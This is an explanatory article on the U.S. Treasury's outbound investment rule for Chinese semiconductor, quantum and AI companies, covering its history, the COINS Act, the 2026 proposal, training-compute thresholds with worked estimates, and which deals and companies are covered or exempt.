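# The U.S. Treasury's outbound investment rule and its provisions on artificial intelligence

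## What is the outbound investment rule, and where did it come from?

The outbound investment rule is a U.S. Treasury Department regulation that limits American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence (AI). It bans some investments and allows others if the investor reports them to Treasury. The rule took effect on January 2, 2025, as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (31 CFR Part 850). Treasury calls the program it created the Outbound Investment Security Program. Congress gave the program its own statute in December 2025, and Treasury proposed a broader successor to the rule, Part 851, on October 22, 2026, but Part 850 remains in force.

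The United States already had two systems for keeping sensitive technology from rivals. Export controls cover goods, software and know-how that leave the country, so a company may need a license to ship an advanced processor to Shanghai. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investment coming into the country. It examines a small share of those investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could put a U.S. business under foreign control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Neither system generally stopped an American fund from buying a stake in a Chinese chip designer, as long as the deal didn't transfer controlled technology.

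The outbound program also differs from CFIUS in that Treasury does not approve or reject deals case by case. Investors must determine for themselves whether the rule covers a deal, and they are held responsible if they get it wrong, so the rule's definitions are very important.

### The basic terms

The duties apply to any "U.S. person," which means a U.S. citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under U.S. law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. A German engineer who invests while in Boston is a U.S. person while there. Under Part 850, "country of concern" means only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so the rule does not cover a start-up in Moscow with no Chinese ties.

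A "covered activity" is work on one of the listed technologies, such as designing a chip or developing a quantum computer. A Chinese company that does such work is a "covered foreign person", though the definition also includes some companies outside China.

A "notifiable transaction" is an investment that the U.S. person may make but must report no later than 30 days after the deal closes. Buying a stake in a private Chinese company that designs ordinary chips is one example. A "prohibited transaction" is one that the U.S. person may not make, such as buying the same stake in a company that develops quantum computers. An investment in an AI company can be notifiable or prohibited, depending on what the company's systems are for and how much computing power went into training them.

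### Why Treasury regulates investment

The U.S. Treasury Department bases its case for the rule partly on the "intangible benefits" that American investors often bring along with their money. The preamble to the final regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists greater standing, help with management, access to networks of investors and talent, entry to markets, and easier access to further financing. For example, a well-known California venture firm that backs a young company improves its reputation, helps it hire, and makes the next investor easier to find.

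This argument is stronger than one about capital alone. A promising Chinese company that loses an American backer can perhaps raise the same sum elsewhere, but it will have more trouble replacing the backer's contacts and reputation. The argument also explains why Treasury aimed the rule at investments likely to bring both money and intangible benefits, and exempted most purchases of publicly traded shares, whose buyers seldom give a company advice or introductions.

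The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress consider the program too narrow. They want the government to regulate portfolio investments too, arguing that these also support Chinese firms in strategic sectors. Some business groups support the narrow design but worry that foreign competitors will take any share of the Chinese market that Americans lose.

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security under President Trump, defended the 2026 proposal in much the same terms as the previous administration had used for the original rule. "It's about the network, the supply chain," he told Reuters, adding that such a web of relationships would be hard to regulate with export controls and other measures (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*).

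President Biden chose semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI in his August 2023 order because progress in them speeds up advanced computing, which can help a military design more sophisticated weapons or break an adversary's codes. Treasury added that private companies increasingly develop and finance these technologies, and that a country of concern may direct companies to obtain them or compel companies to hand them to its military and security services. By that reasoning, a stake in a Chinese AI company can be a risk even if the company has no military customer today.

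### From executive order to final rule

By then, Congress had been considering outbound investment for years. Early versions of the 2018 bill that strengthened CFIUS also addressed it, but lawmakers and officials weakened or cut those provisions, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. Later bills variously proposed compulsory reporting, bans by sector, sanctions on particular companies, and a case-by-case review that some people called a "reverse CFIUS".

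President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023, before Congress had settled on an outbound investment measure. The order told Treasury to set up a two-tier program. Investors would have to report deals involving technologies that "may contribute" to the threat to national security, and would be barred from deals involving technologies that posed a "particularly acute" threat. An annex named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern, but the president could change the list.

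Treasury published an advance notice of its plans on the same day and asked for comments. It received 60 letters, many from business associations, which mostly wanted clearer definitions, a better fit with other government programs, and a narrow scope that would not hurt American competitiveness. Treasury followed with a proposed rule on June 21, 2024, which included a full draft of the regulation. For AI, Treasury had not yet decided how much computing power would trigger a ban, and offered alternatives.

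That draft drew over 40 more letters. One commenter wanted companies that threaten national security barred from all U.S. capital markets, while others asked for a rule no more burdensome than its purpose required. The Treasury Department issued the final rule on October 28, 2024 and published it on November 15. It took effect on January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after the order.

### The legal footing

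Part 850 is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict certain economic dealings after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Biden declared such an emergency in Executive Order 14105 over the progress of countries of concern in sensitive technologies, and directed the Treasury secretary to write regulations.

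The program depends on a national emergency that the president must renew each summer. Despite their differences on China policy, both Biden and Trump have renewed it, Biden in August 2024 and Trump in August 2025 and again on August 3, 2026. The latest Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), extends the emergency for a year beyond August 9, 2026 and repeats the concern about intangible benefits.

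It was uncertain whether the rule would survive when Trump returned to office, weeks after it took effect. In February 2025 he issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that put the Biden order under review. The review was to examine whether the program had "sufficient controls to address national security threats", in words quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which meant considering whether the rule was too weak. Treasury kept administering Part 850 in the meantime.

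### The COINS Act

On December 18, 2025, Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defense authorization law. The Act's main section adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the outbound investment program no longer needs a declared emergency to have a legal basis.

The existing rules continue to apply to investors until Treasury issues new ones, as the law firm Dechert notes in *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The Act gives Treasury 450 days from enactment, until March 13, 2027, to issue the new rules.

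Congress made reporting the minimum requirement and left the extent of any bans to Treasury. The statute's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), requires the Treasury secretary to issue regulations that make investors report covered deals. It says the secretary "may prohibit" deals in the technologies that Treasury puts in the prohibited class, and investors must report any such deal that the secretary chooses not to ban.

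The Act extends the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, subject to a condition, Venezuela. It also adds two sectors to the original three: high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems, meaning craft and missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Treasury sets the technical limits within each sector and can add more sectors after consulting Congress and taking public comment.

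Other provisions respond to complaints about the burden on investors. Treasury should, as far as practicable, choose the least burdensome rule that achieves its purpose. It must also give investors a way to get confidential, non-binding feedback on whether a transaction would be prohibited. This is much more limited than the case-by-case review that some lawmakers wanted.

The law's general sections, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), authorize $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years. They also give the president a separate power to impose sanctions. The president may bar U.S. persons from investing in Chinese companies that knowingly have significant operations in the defense or surveillance sectors, or from buying significant amounts of those companies' shares or debt. This power applies regardless of which technology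 a company develops.

The Act expires after seven years, on December 18, 2032, unless Congress extends it. It leaves the president's emergency powers intact, so a future president could presumably use IEEPA if the statute lapsed.

### The 2026 proposal

Treasury issued its draft of the new regulations, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, on October 22, 2026. The draft would keep many definitions from Part 850, apply to the Act's longer list of countries and sectors, and add biotechnology as a sixth sector. For AI, it would replace the two tiers with a flat ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system.

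The proposal covers every country on the Act's list except Venezuela. Congress had listed Venezuela only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and U.S. forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Shalal reports Treasury's view that Maduro's government "no longer exists" and that the present one, under his former deputy Delcy Rodríguez, does not meet the definition. Treasury added, without elaborating, that the rule could still apply to certain investments in Venezuelan entities. This may be because the Act's definitions also cover foreign companies that are controlled or at least half owned by a listed country or an entity based in one, which could include a Venezuelan company with a Chinese majority owner.

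The breadth of the draft surprised some observers because Trump had taken a softer line on technology trade with China and had hosted President Xi Jinping for a state visit only a month earlier. Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud of the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), call the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad". They credit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and see the draft as a sign that competition over technology sets hard limits on Trump's deal-making with Beijing. That reading is plausible, but Congress had already required new regulations by March 2027, so the timing is weak evidence of the administration's intentions. The AI ban is better evidence, because the Act left that choice to Treasury.

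Comments on the proposal are due by December 7, 2026, and as of December 5 Treasury had not issued a final version. Ryan Majerus, a former U.S. trade official, called the draft "just the first step in a fairly long process" in Wiseman and Tang (2026), *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Treasury could still meet the statutory deadline, which falls 96 days after comments close. In 2024 it issued a final rule 85 days after comments closed, but that rule was narrower, and Treasury might miss the deadline this time. Even if Treasury finishes on time, the rule may not bind investors immediately, because the Act requires a reasonable period for them to prepare. In 2024 they had a little over two months.

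Treasury proposes to add dates of applicability to Part 850 and its successor, Part 851, so that each would continue to govern what people did while it was in force. An investor who made a prohibited investment in 2025 would still be liable under Part 850, even if the investigation began years after Part 851 replaced it.

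## Which AI systems trigger a ban or a report?

Part 850 can ban an investment in a Chinese company, or require the investor to report it, based on the purpose of the company's AI systems or the amount of computation used to train them. If both a ban and a reporting duty would apply, the ban takes priority. If none of the company's systems meets the criteria, the AI provisions neither ban the investment nor require a report.

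### What counts as an AI system

Section 850.202 of the rule defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that humans set. Such a system takes in data about the environment, turns it into a model through automated statistical analysis, and uses the model to classify, predict, recommend or decide. The definition also includes any software, hardware, tool or application that runs even partly on such a system.

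Part 850's definition of an AI system excludes little modern software. It covers chatbots, for example, and phone apps that use a neural network to sharpen photographs. Whether a system triggers a ban or a report therefore depends almost entirely on the criteria for use and computing power.

### The two tiers

Section 850.224 lists the activities that lead to a ban. Section 850.217 lists those that lead only to a report, and it applies to systems the ban does not cover.

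| Criterion | Investment banned | Investment reportable, if not banned |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System designed exclusively for such a use, or intended for it by the company | System designed for such a use, but not exclusively |
| Other uses | None | System intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robotic systems |
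| Training compute, any system | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ operations | No separate threshold; the general 10²³ applies |

Digital forensics means recovering evidence from computers and phones, and penetration testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Biological sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins.

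The rule's examples of military use include target identification, combat simulation, control of military vehicles, weapons design and combat logistics. The U.S. Treasury Department clarified in the final rule that weapons design includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For intelligence and surveillance, the examples include image recognition, location tracking, and the mining of text, audio or video.

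The rule distinguishes what a system is "designed" for from what the company "intended" it for. For example, a company in Shenzhen might build drone navigation software with features that suit both battlefield scouting and crop surveys. The software is designed for a military use, but not exclusively, so an investment in the company is reportable. If the company also plans to sell the software to the army, the investment is banned, even if most of its customers are farmers. Probably few systems are designed for a military use but not intended for one, because companies seldom build features for customers they don't plan to sell to.

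An outsider can check a company's products more easily than its intentions. One commenter on the 2024 proposed rule asked Treasury to take its definition of an AI system from the Commerce Department's export controls, partly so that companies wouldn't have to make subjective judgments about intended use. Treasury declined, saying that investment restrictions may have to cover technologies that are less advanced than export-controlled items or that come earlier in development. That is a good reason for a different definition, but it doesn't make intended use easier to judge.

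### What counts as developing

The criteria apply to companies that "develop" an AI system. Section 850.211 defines the word to include any stage before serial production, such as research, design, testing of prototypes and "substantive modification". A company can therefore develop an AI system without training a model from scratch, for example by removing the safeguards from somebody else's model.

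Many ordinary businesses adapt models built by others, and Treasury did not want to treat all of them as AI developers. The final rule therefore makes an exception for a company that customizes, configures or fine-tunes a third party's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. A hospital group that fine-tunes a large model to summarize its own patient records does not trigger the ban on that basis alone. If it starts to sell the adapted model to other hospitals, the exception no longer applies.

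The carve-out does not cover military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. Cybersecurity is not one of these exclusions, and the U.S. Treasury Department confirms that a company may fine-tune a model to protect its own network without triggering the ban.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of computational operations used to train a system. Developers seldom publish that number, but many disclose how large a model is and how much data they trained it on. A common rule of thumb, which is not part of the regulation, turns those two figures into an estimate:

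training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only those active parameters belong in the estimate. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

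6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's training compute is 33 times the reporting threshold but a third of the threshold for a ban. Compute alone would make an investment in DeepSeek reportable, though an investor would still have to check what the company's systems are for. To reach the ban threshold of 10²⁵ operations with the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 45 trillion tokens.

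GLM-5, a larger model that the Beijing company Zhipu released in February 2026, also falls below the compute threshold for a ban. Zhipu reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. But Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so a deal that would otherwise be reportable is banned.

The reporting threshold covers even quite small models. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about seven times the threshold.

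These estimates cover only the main stage of training. Later stages add to the total, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks. If an investor's estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the deal could therefore be banned rather than just reportable.

If an AI system combines several models, the investor has to add up the compute used to train them. For example, a company might combine a language model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and an image model trained with 5 × 10²⁴. Neither model reaches the threshold for a ban on its own, but the combined system does, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

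The other rule concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total. For example, training a student with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, too few on their own to require even a report. If its teacher has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the teacher adds 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and an investment in the student's developer is banned.

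Without this rule, a company could get much of a large model's ability while reporting only a small model's compute. The rule is hard to apply when the teacher is a commercial model whose owner keeps the training details secret. The investor then has to rely on outside estimates, and may not learn which teacher the company used.

### Why Treasury chose these thresholds

In the 2024 proposed rule, Treasury offered three possible thresholds for a general ban: 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Several commenters asked for 10²⁶, the least restrictive. They argued that it would better single out the systems that pose acute threats and would match President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used the same threshold for models that American developers had to report to the government. One commenter pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵ operations.

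The U.S. Treasury Department chose 10²⁵ operations after looking at how many models existed at each level from 10²³ to 10²⁶, what kind they were and where they came from. It also consulted government experts and considered how training compute was likely to grow. It chose its thresholds mainly because they would capture a number of models from a country of concern that were large and capable enough to matter for national security. No Chinese developer had publicly reached 10²⁶ operations by then, so a ban at that level would probably have applied to no one.

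The executive order had set the biological threshold at 10²³ operations, but Treasury chose 10²⁴, as one commenter recommended. Treasury was thus ten times stricter than the order on AI in general and ten times more lenient on biology. The difference affects models like xTrimoPGLM, which the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University trained on protein sequences. Training its 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is above the order's threshold but below Treasury's, so under Part 850 the model triggers a report but not a ban.

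### Objections to the criteria

Some commenters doubted that compute was a good measure of danger. One wanted biological models to trigger only a report, not a ban, arguing that the evidence linking training compute to biological risk was inconclusive, that life sciences research was unusually open, and that reports would help the government understand such models. Another thought that separate rules on biological data would work better. Treasury kept the ban and replied that its thresholds captured Chinese biological models with implications for national security, but this did not show that compute tracks the risk.

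One commenter accepted that compute had limitations but defended it as easier to administer than the alternatives. This is probably the best argument for it, because investors can estimate compute from two figures that many developers publish, and no comparable figure exists for how dangerous a model is. But a compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 was comparable to leading American systems of its time by DeepSeek's own tests, yet its estimated training compute was well below the threshold for a ban.

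Another commenter asked Treasury to separate civilian from military technology, so that American firms could still enter some civilian markets in China. Treasury answered that it had already tailored each technical description and end use to a focused security purpose, and pointed to the carve-out for internal fine-tuning. That answer is harder to apply to robotics, because the reporting duty covers AI intended for "the control of robotic systems" even if the use is not military. The Rhodium Group notes that Part 850 never defines the phrase. On a plain reading, it could cover a company that makes warehouse robots or robot vacuum cleaners. The burden is modest, since the investor can still make the deal and only has to report it.

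A commenter suggested that the U.S. Treasury Department license otherwise banned deals if the parties could show that the AI system would not reach military, intelligence or mass-surveillance users. The commenter also asked Treasury to publish a list of applications open to investment regardless of their compute. Treasury rejected the licenses as slow and costly to run, and doubted that it would grant many, because systems that meet the criteria can have both civilian and military uses. It also rejected the list because AI applications changed too quickly for anyone to keep one complete, and noted that investors were free to back any application that fell outside the criteria.

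Treasury was more open to a commenter's suggestion to make the rule stricter by banning investment in the computing clusters that train the most advanced models, defined by their capacity and by network speeds above 100 gigabits per second. Treasury said it would consider something similar in a later update, but needed time to work out how to exclude clusters that serve consumers and businesses. It also committed to reviewing the compute thresholds periodically with the Commerce Department and other agencies.

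### The proposed flat ban

Treasury's 2026 proposal would drop the thresholds instead of adjusting them and apply the flat ban to developers of any "super intelligence system", or "SI system". Stan (2026) explains in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in an executive order of September 29, 2026, and Treasury adopted the term. The name therefore does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

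According to the Rhodium Group, the proposed definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. That would end the old uncertainty about robots by banning them all. Part 850's current definition of an AI system is also broad, but most systems that meet it trigger neither a ban nor a report because they don't meet the criteria for use and compute. Under the proposal, meeting the definition would be enough to trigger the ban. The law firm alert WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the change "significantly more restrictive" than the present tiers.

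The change would turn an investment in DeepSeek from reportable to banned without any calculation. American venture capital firms could also be barred from investing in Chinese start-ups that make translation software or farm robots, which investors do not now have to consider security risks. The meaning of "develop" would also matter more, because many start-ups build products on models that other companies have trained.

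The Rhodium Group attributes the decision to drop the thresholds to AI advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The worked examples support this. GLM-5 came out more than a year after DeepSeek-V3, and both are below a threshold that Treasury set in 2024 to catch the systems of greatest concern. A lower threshold would catch them, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, so Treasury would have to keep lowering it. A flat ban would also spare investors from estimating a secret teacher model's compute or guessing at a company's intentions.

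Supporters also make a broader case. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". If so, an AI company's civilian purpose offers little reassurance, because the army may later use the skills and software the company builds with American help.

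But that argument is much stronger for a developer of large general models than for a maker of photo apps, and the proposal would treat the two alike. In 2024 Treasury defended the rule by noting that AI applications below the thresholds faced no restrictions. If compute is a weak measure, that is as much a reason to find a better one, or to lower the threshold and keep a reporting tier below it, as to ban everything. Critics can also cite the COINS Act's preference for the least burdensome effective rule to support such a middle course.

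A flat ban would also end the reports on permitted AI deals, from which Treasury now learns which Chinese companies attract American money and what they are working on. Investors from other countries could still make such deals. The Rhodium Group expects concerns about an uneven playing field to lead Washington to press its trading partners for similar restrictions. If they refuse, Chinese AI companies could replace some of the lost money and contacts from other countries, and American investors would give up their returns for a smaller gain in security.

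## Which companies and deals are covered, and which are exempt?

Part 850 restricts an investment linked to an AI system that meets its criteria only if three other conditions hold. The developer, or a company closely tied to it, must count as Chinese. The deal must be of a kind that the rule lists, and the investor must know the relevant facts or have reason to know them. Even then, an exception may apply.

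### Who counts as Chinese

The rule's term is "person of a country of concern". Under Part 850 it includes:

- citizens and permanent residents of China, Hong Kong or Macau, unless they are also U.S. citizens or permanent residents;
- companies and other organizations with their place of incorporation, headquarters or principal place of business there, the last meaning the place from which managers direct the company;
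- Chinese government bodies and political parties, anyone acting for the government, and companies that the government controls or at least half owns;
- companies anywhere in which any of these people or bodies hold at least 50 percent of the equity, the votes or the board's voting power.

The 50 percent rule adds holdings together and also applies to subsidiaries further down the chain. For example, if three Chinese citizens each own 20 percent of an AI company incorporated and run in Singapore, the company counts as Chinese because together they hold 60 percent. If one of them becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the Chinese share falls to 40 percent and the company no longer counts, as long as the other two don't control half the votes or the board. The definition makes no exception for American companies, so on a plain reading, a California start-up could count as Chinese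 if Chinese founders on work visas owned most of it.

### Covered foreign persons

A Chinese individual or company is a "covered foreign person" if it engages in a covered activity. DeepSeek qualifies because it develops models using more compute than the reporting threshold.

The rule also covers companies anywhere in the world that depend financially on such a developer. The company must hold a board seat, a voting or equity interest, or a contractual power to direct the developer's management. It must also get more than half of its revenue or net income from the developer, or incur more than half of its capital spending or operating expenses through it. The contract provision matters because many Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands parent that controls the Chinese business by contract instead of owning its shares.

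An investor tests each of the four financial measures separately. If a Japanese company gets 20 percent of its revenue from a Chinese AI developer and incurs 31 percent of its capital spending through it, the investor does not combine the two figures to reach 51 percent, and the company is not a covered foreign person. Within one measure, however, the investor adds up the amounts from different Chinese developers, so a company that gets 30 percent of its revenue from one and 25 percent from another exceeds 50 percent. The investor leaves out any developer that accounts for less than $50,000 a year. For the figures, the investor uses the latest audited accounts or, if there are none, unaudited accounts, an independent appraisal or a good-faith estimate, in that order.

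Joint ventures have their own rule, because the Chinese partner might not do any sensitive work itself. Suppose a Chinese appliance maker with no AI business forms a joint venture in Vietnam with an American company to develop software that controls robots. The appliance maker becomes a covered foreign person by joining the venture, and the American company must report the deal.

### Why there is no list of targets

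Treasury does not publish a list of covered foreign persons. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that Treasury considered and rejected a public database when it wrote Part 850. A complete list would be hard to maintain because a company's status depends on its current activities and owners. Investors might also assume that any company missing from the list was safe to invest in. Treasury kept the power to name particular companies when doing so is in the national interest, but expected to use it rarely.

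The COINS Act allows but does not require a database. The database would not be exhaustive, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), so investors would still have to check companies not listed in it.

Under Part 850, a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is banned if the target is on the Commerce Department's Entity List or Military End User List, or meets Commerce's definition of a military-intelligence end user. The ban also applies if the target is on Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies, is at least half owned by people or companies on that list, is on Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, or is a designated foreign terrorist organization. A listing has this effect only if the target also engages in a covered activity, so a furniture maker on the Entity List would not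 come under the outbound rule for that reason alone.

### The Manus case

Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company is covered. Its main product is an agent, software that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus in 2025, and Treasury reviewed the deal. The Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

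Whether the rule applies depends on what the investor knew about the target when it acquired its stake. If managers were still directing Manus from China when the deal closed, a later move to Singapore would not have changed the company's status on that date. If Manus had already moved its management out of China and was neither headquartered nor incorporated there, its status would have depended mainly on ownership. Founders' stakes usually shrink as new investors come in, so a start-up can fall below the 50 percent ownership threshold while the same people continue to run it.

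Treasury would also have had to show that Manus was doing covered work. Manus built its agent on models that other companies had trained. Building on them counts as development only if Manus did something like substantively modify them. Connecting an unmodified model to a web browser probably doesn't qualify, even if the product is much more useful than the model alone. The rule can therefore fail to cover a company with Chinese founders and an advanced product, because Chinese ownership is below 50 percent or because the company doesn't modify the underlying models.

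### Which deals the rule covers

Part 850 covers six kinds of investment in a covered foreign person, whether the U.S. person makes them directly or through an intermediary:

- **Equity.** The investor buys shares or a "contingent equity interest", such as a note that can later convert into shares.
- **Loans that resemble equity.** The lender gets a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that are not typical of a loan.
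- **Conversions.** The investor turns a contingent interest into equity, if it acquired that interest on or after January 2, 2025.
- **New operations in China.** The investor acquires, leases or develops land, operations or other assets there, knowing or planning that this will create a covered foreign person or bring a Chinese person into a covered activity.
- **Joint ventures.** The investor forms a venture with a Chinese person, in any country, knowing that the venture will engage in a covered activity or plans to.
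- **Stakes in foreign funds.** The investor becomes a limited partner, meaning a passive investor, in a non-U.S. fund that it knows is likely to invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, and the fund then makes a covered investment.

An ordinary bank loan to a Chinese AI company is not a covered transaction, even if the company pledges shares as security. But if the borrower defaults and the bank takes the shares, it has acquired equity. That can be a covered transaction unless the borrower pledged the shares before January 2, 2025, or the bank did not know when it made the loan that the shares were in a covered foreign person.

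A single investment can also involve two covered transactions. An American who buys a convertible note from a Chinese AI start-up and later exchanges it for shares has to assess both steps under the rule. If the start-up trained a much larger model in between, the purchase of the note could be reportable and the conversion banned.

The rule treats American and foreign funds differently because an American fund is itself a U.S. person. A pension plan in Ohio that invests in a California venture fund does not have to report the fund's Chinese deals, because the fund must report them itself. If the same plan invests in a Hong Kong fund, there may be no other U.S. person responsible for the deals, so the rule requires the plan to report them.

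### What the investor has to know

An investor's duties generally depend on what it knows, and Part 850 defines knowledge broadly. An investor "knows" a fact if it is aware of the fact, is aware of a high probability that the fact exists, or has "reason to know" of it. Treasury can find that an investor had reason to know something that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have uncovered.

The U.S. Treasury Department judges the inquiry on all the circumstances. It considers what the investor asked the target, what contractual assurances it obtained or sought, and whether it checked public information and commercial databases. It also looks for warning signs and deliberate ignorance. For example, a fund might ask a start-up in Hangzhou how much compute it used to train its model and receive a vague answer. If the start-up then refuses to sign a warranty and the fund invests anyway, the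 fund will have trouble arguing that it didn't know.

One commenter on the 2024 proposed rule objected that venture investors would find it difficult and costly to identify Chinese persons, partly because regulatory changes in China had made company information harder to get. Treasury replied that the rule would affect a relatively modest number of deals and that routine checks would sometimes be enough. Routine checks may be enough for most deals, but they help little when a target cannot or will not answer. In that case, the investor's best protection is a record of serious attempts to get the information, because Treasury takes those efforts into account.

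Other commenters wanted Treasury to give opinions on particular deals. Treasury refused, saying the number and complexity of deals would make this an inefficient use of its staff. Instead it has published general guidance, which by October 2026 included answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions.

An investor that learns only after closing that a deal was covered must report it within 30 days of finding out, even if the deal was banned. Filing this report does not settle whether the investor should have known earlier.

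### Foreign subsidiaries and Americans abroad

An American company cannot avoid the rule by investing through a foreign subsidiary. Under Part 850, a foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if a U.S. person holds more than 50 percent of its votes or its board's voting power. A foreign fund also counts if its general partner or investment adviser is a U.S. person.

When a company is owned through other companies, a majority stake counts in full and a smaller one counts in proportion. Suppose an American company owns 60 percent of an Irish company, which owns 55 percent of a Singapore company. Because the American company controls the Irish one, it counts as owning the full 55 percent, and the Singapore company is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owned only 40 percent of the Irish one, it would count as owning 22 percent of the Singapore company (40 percent of 55),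 which is not enough to make it a controlled foreign entity.

The American parent must report its controlled entity's reportable deals as if they were its own. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the entity from making deals that would be banned for a U.S. person. In judging those steps, Treasury considers compliance agreements with the entity, the parent's use of its shareholder rights, staff training, internal controls and audits.

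A separate provision applies to Americans who hold senior posts at foreign firms that no U.S. person controls. They may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be banned for a U.S. person. For example, an American partner at a Singapore venture firm may not vote to approve such a deal. The partner can comply by taking no part in the decision, the deal documents or the negotiations with the target, and the firm can then go ahead with the deal. Under Part 850 this provision applies only to banned deals, so the partner may direct a deal that would only have to be reported.

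### The exceptions

Section 850.501 exempts certain investments from both the ban and the reporting duty. The broadest exception covers securities that trade on an exchange or over the counter in any country. It also covers shares in funds registered with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, such as mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, and in business development companies, regulated funds that mostly finance smaller businesses. Derivatives are exempt if they give the holder no right to acquire the target's equity or assets and no rights that go with equity. A contract that simply pays out when a Chinese company's share price rises would qualify.

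A limited partner's investment in a private fund is exempt if the partner has committed no more than $2 million, counting any vehicles that invest alongside the fund. An endowment that commits $1.5 million to a fund and $600,000 to a parallel vehicle is over the limit. A larger commitment is also exempt if the partner has a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the partner's money for a deal that would be banned or reportable for a U.S. person. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, funds can put this assurance in a side letter or give American investors an "excuse right" to stay out of such deals. The fund can still invest in a Chinese AI company with its other partners' money.

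All of these exceptions for securities, funds and derivatives apply only if the investment gives the U.S. person no rights in the covered company beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". These protections include the power to block a sale of nearly all the company's assets and the right to buy more shares so that a new issue doesn't dilute the investor's stake. The rule does not list a right to approve the annual budget or choose the chief executive among them. The condition fits Treasury's concern about intangible benefits, because an investor with these additional rights is more likely to help run the company.

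The other exceptions are narrower:

- **Buyouts.** A U.S. person may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if it is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.
- **Deals within a company.** An American parent may fund its controlled foreign entity's ordinary operations, and may maintain covered activities that the entity began before January 2, 2025. A parent could keep funding a Shanghai subsidiary's existing work on warehouse robots, but not a new line of penetration-testing software.
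- **Earlier commitments.** An investor may pay money that it was already bound to provide before January 2, 2025, when a fund manager calls for it.
- **Employee shares.** An American engineer at a Chinese AI company may accept shares or options as pay, and may exercise the options.
- **Syndicated loans.** A bank may receive voting shares after a default if it belongs to a lending group, does not lead it, and cannot act against the borrower on its own.

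Treasury can also exempt certain deals involving a country that addresses similar risks through its own measures. Some commenters feared that the exemption would favor foreign competitors if their governments' programs were weaker. Treasury answered that U.S. persons would benefit because the exemption would free them from obligations under the rule.

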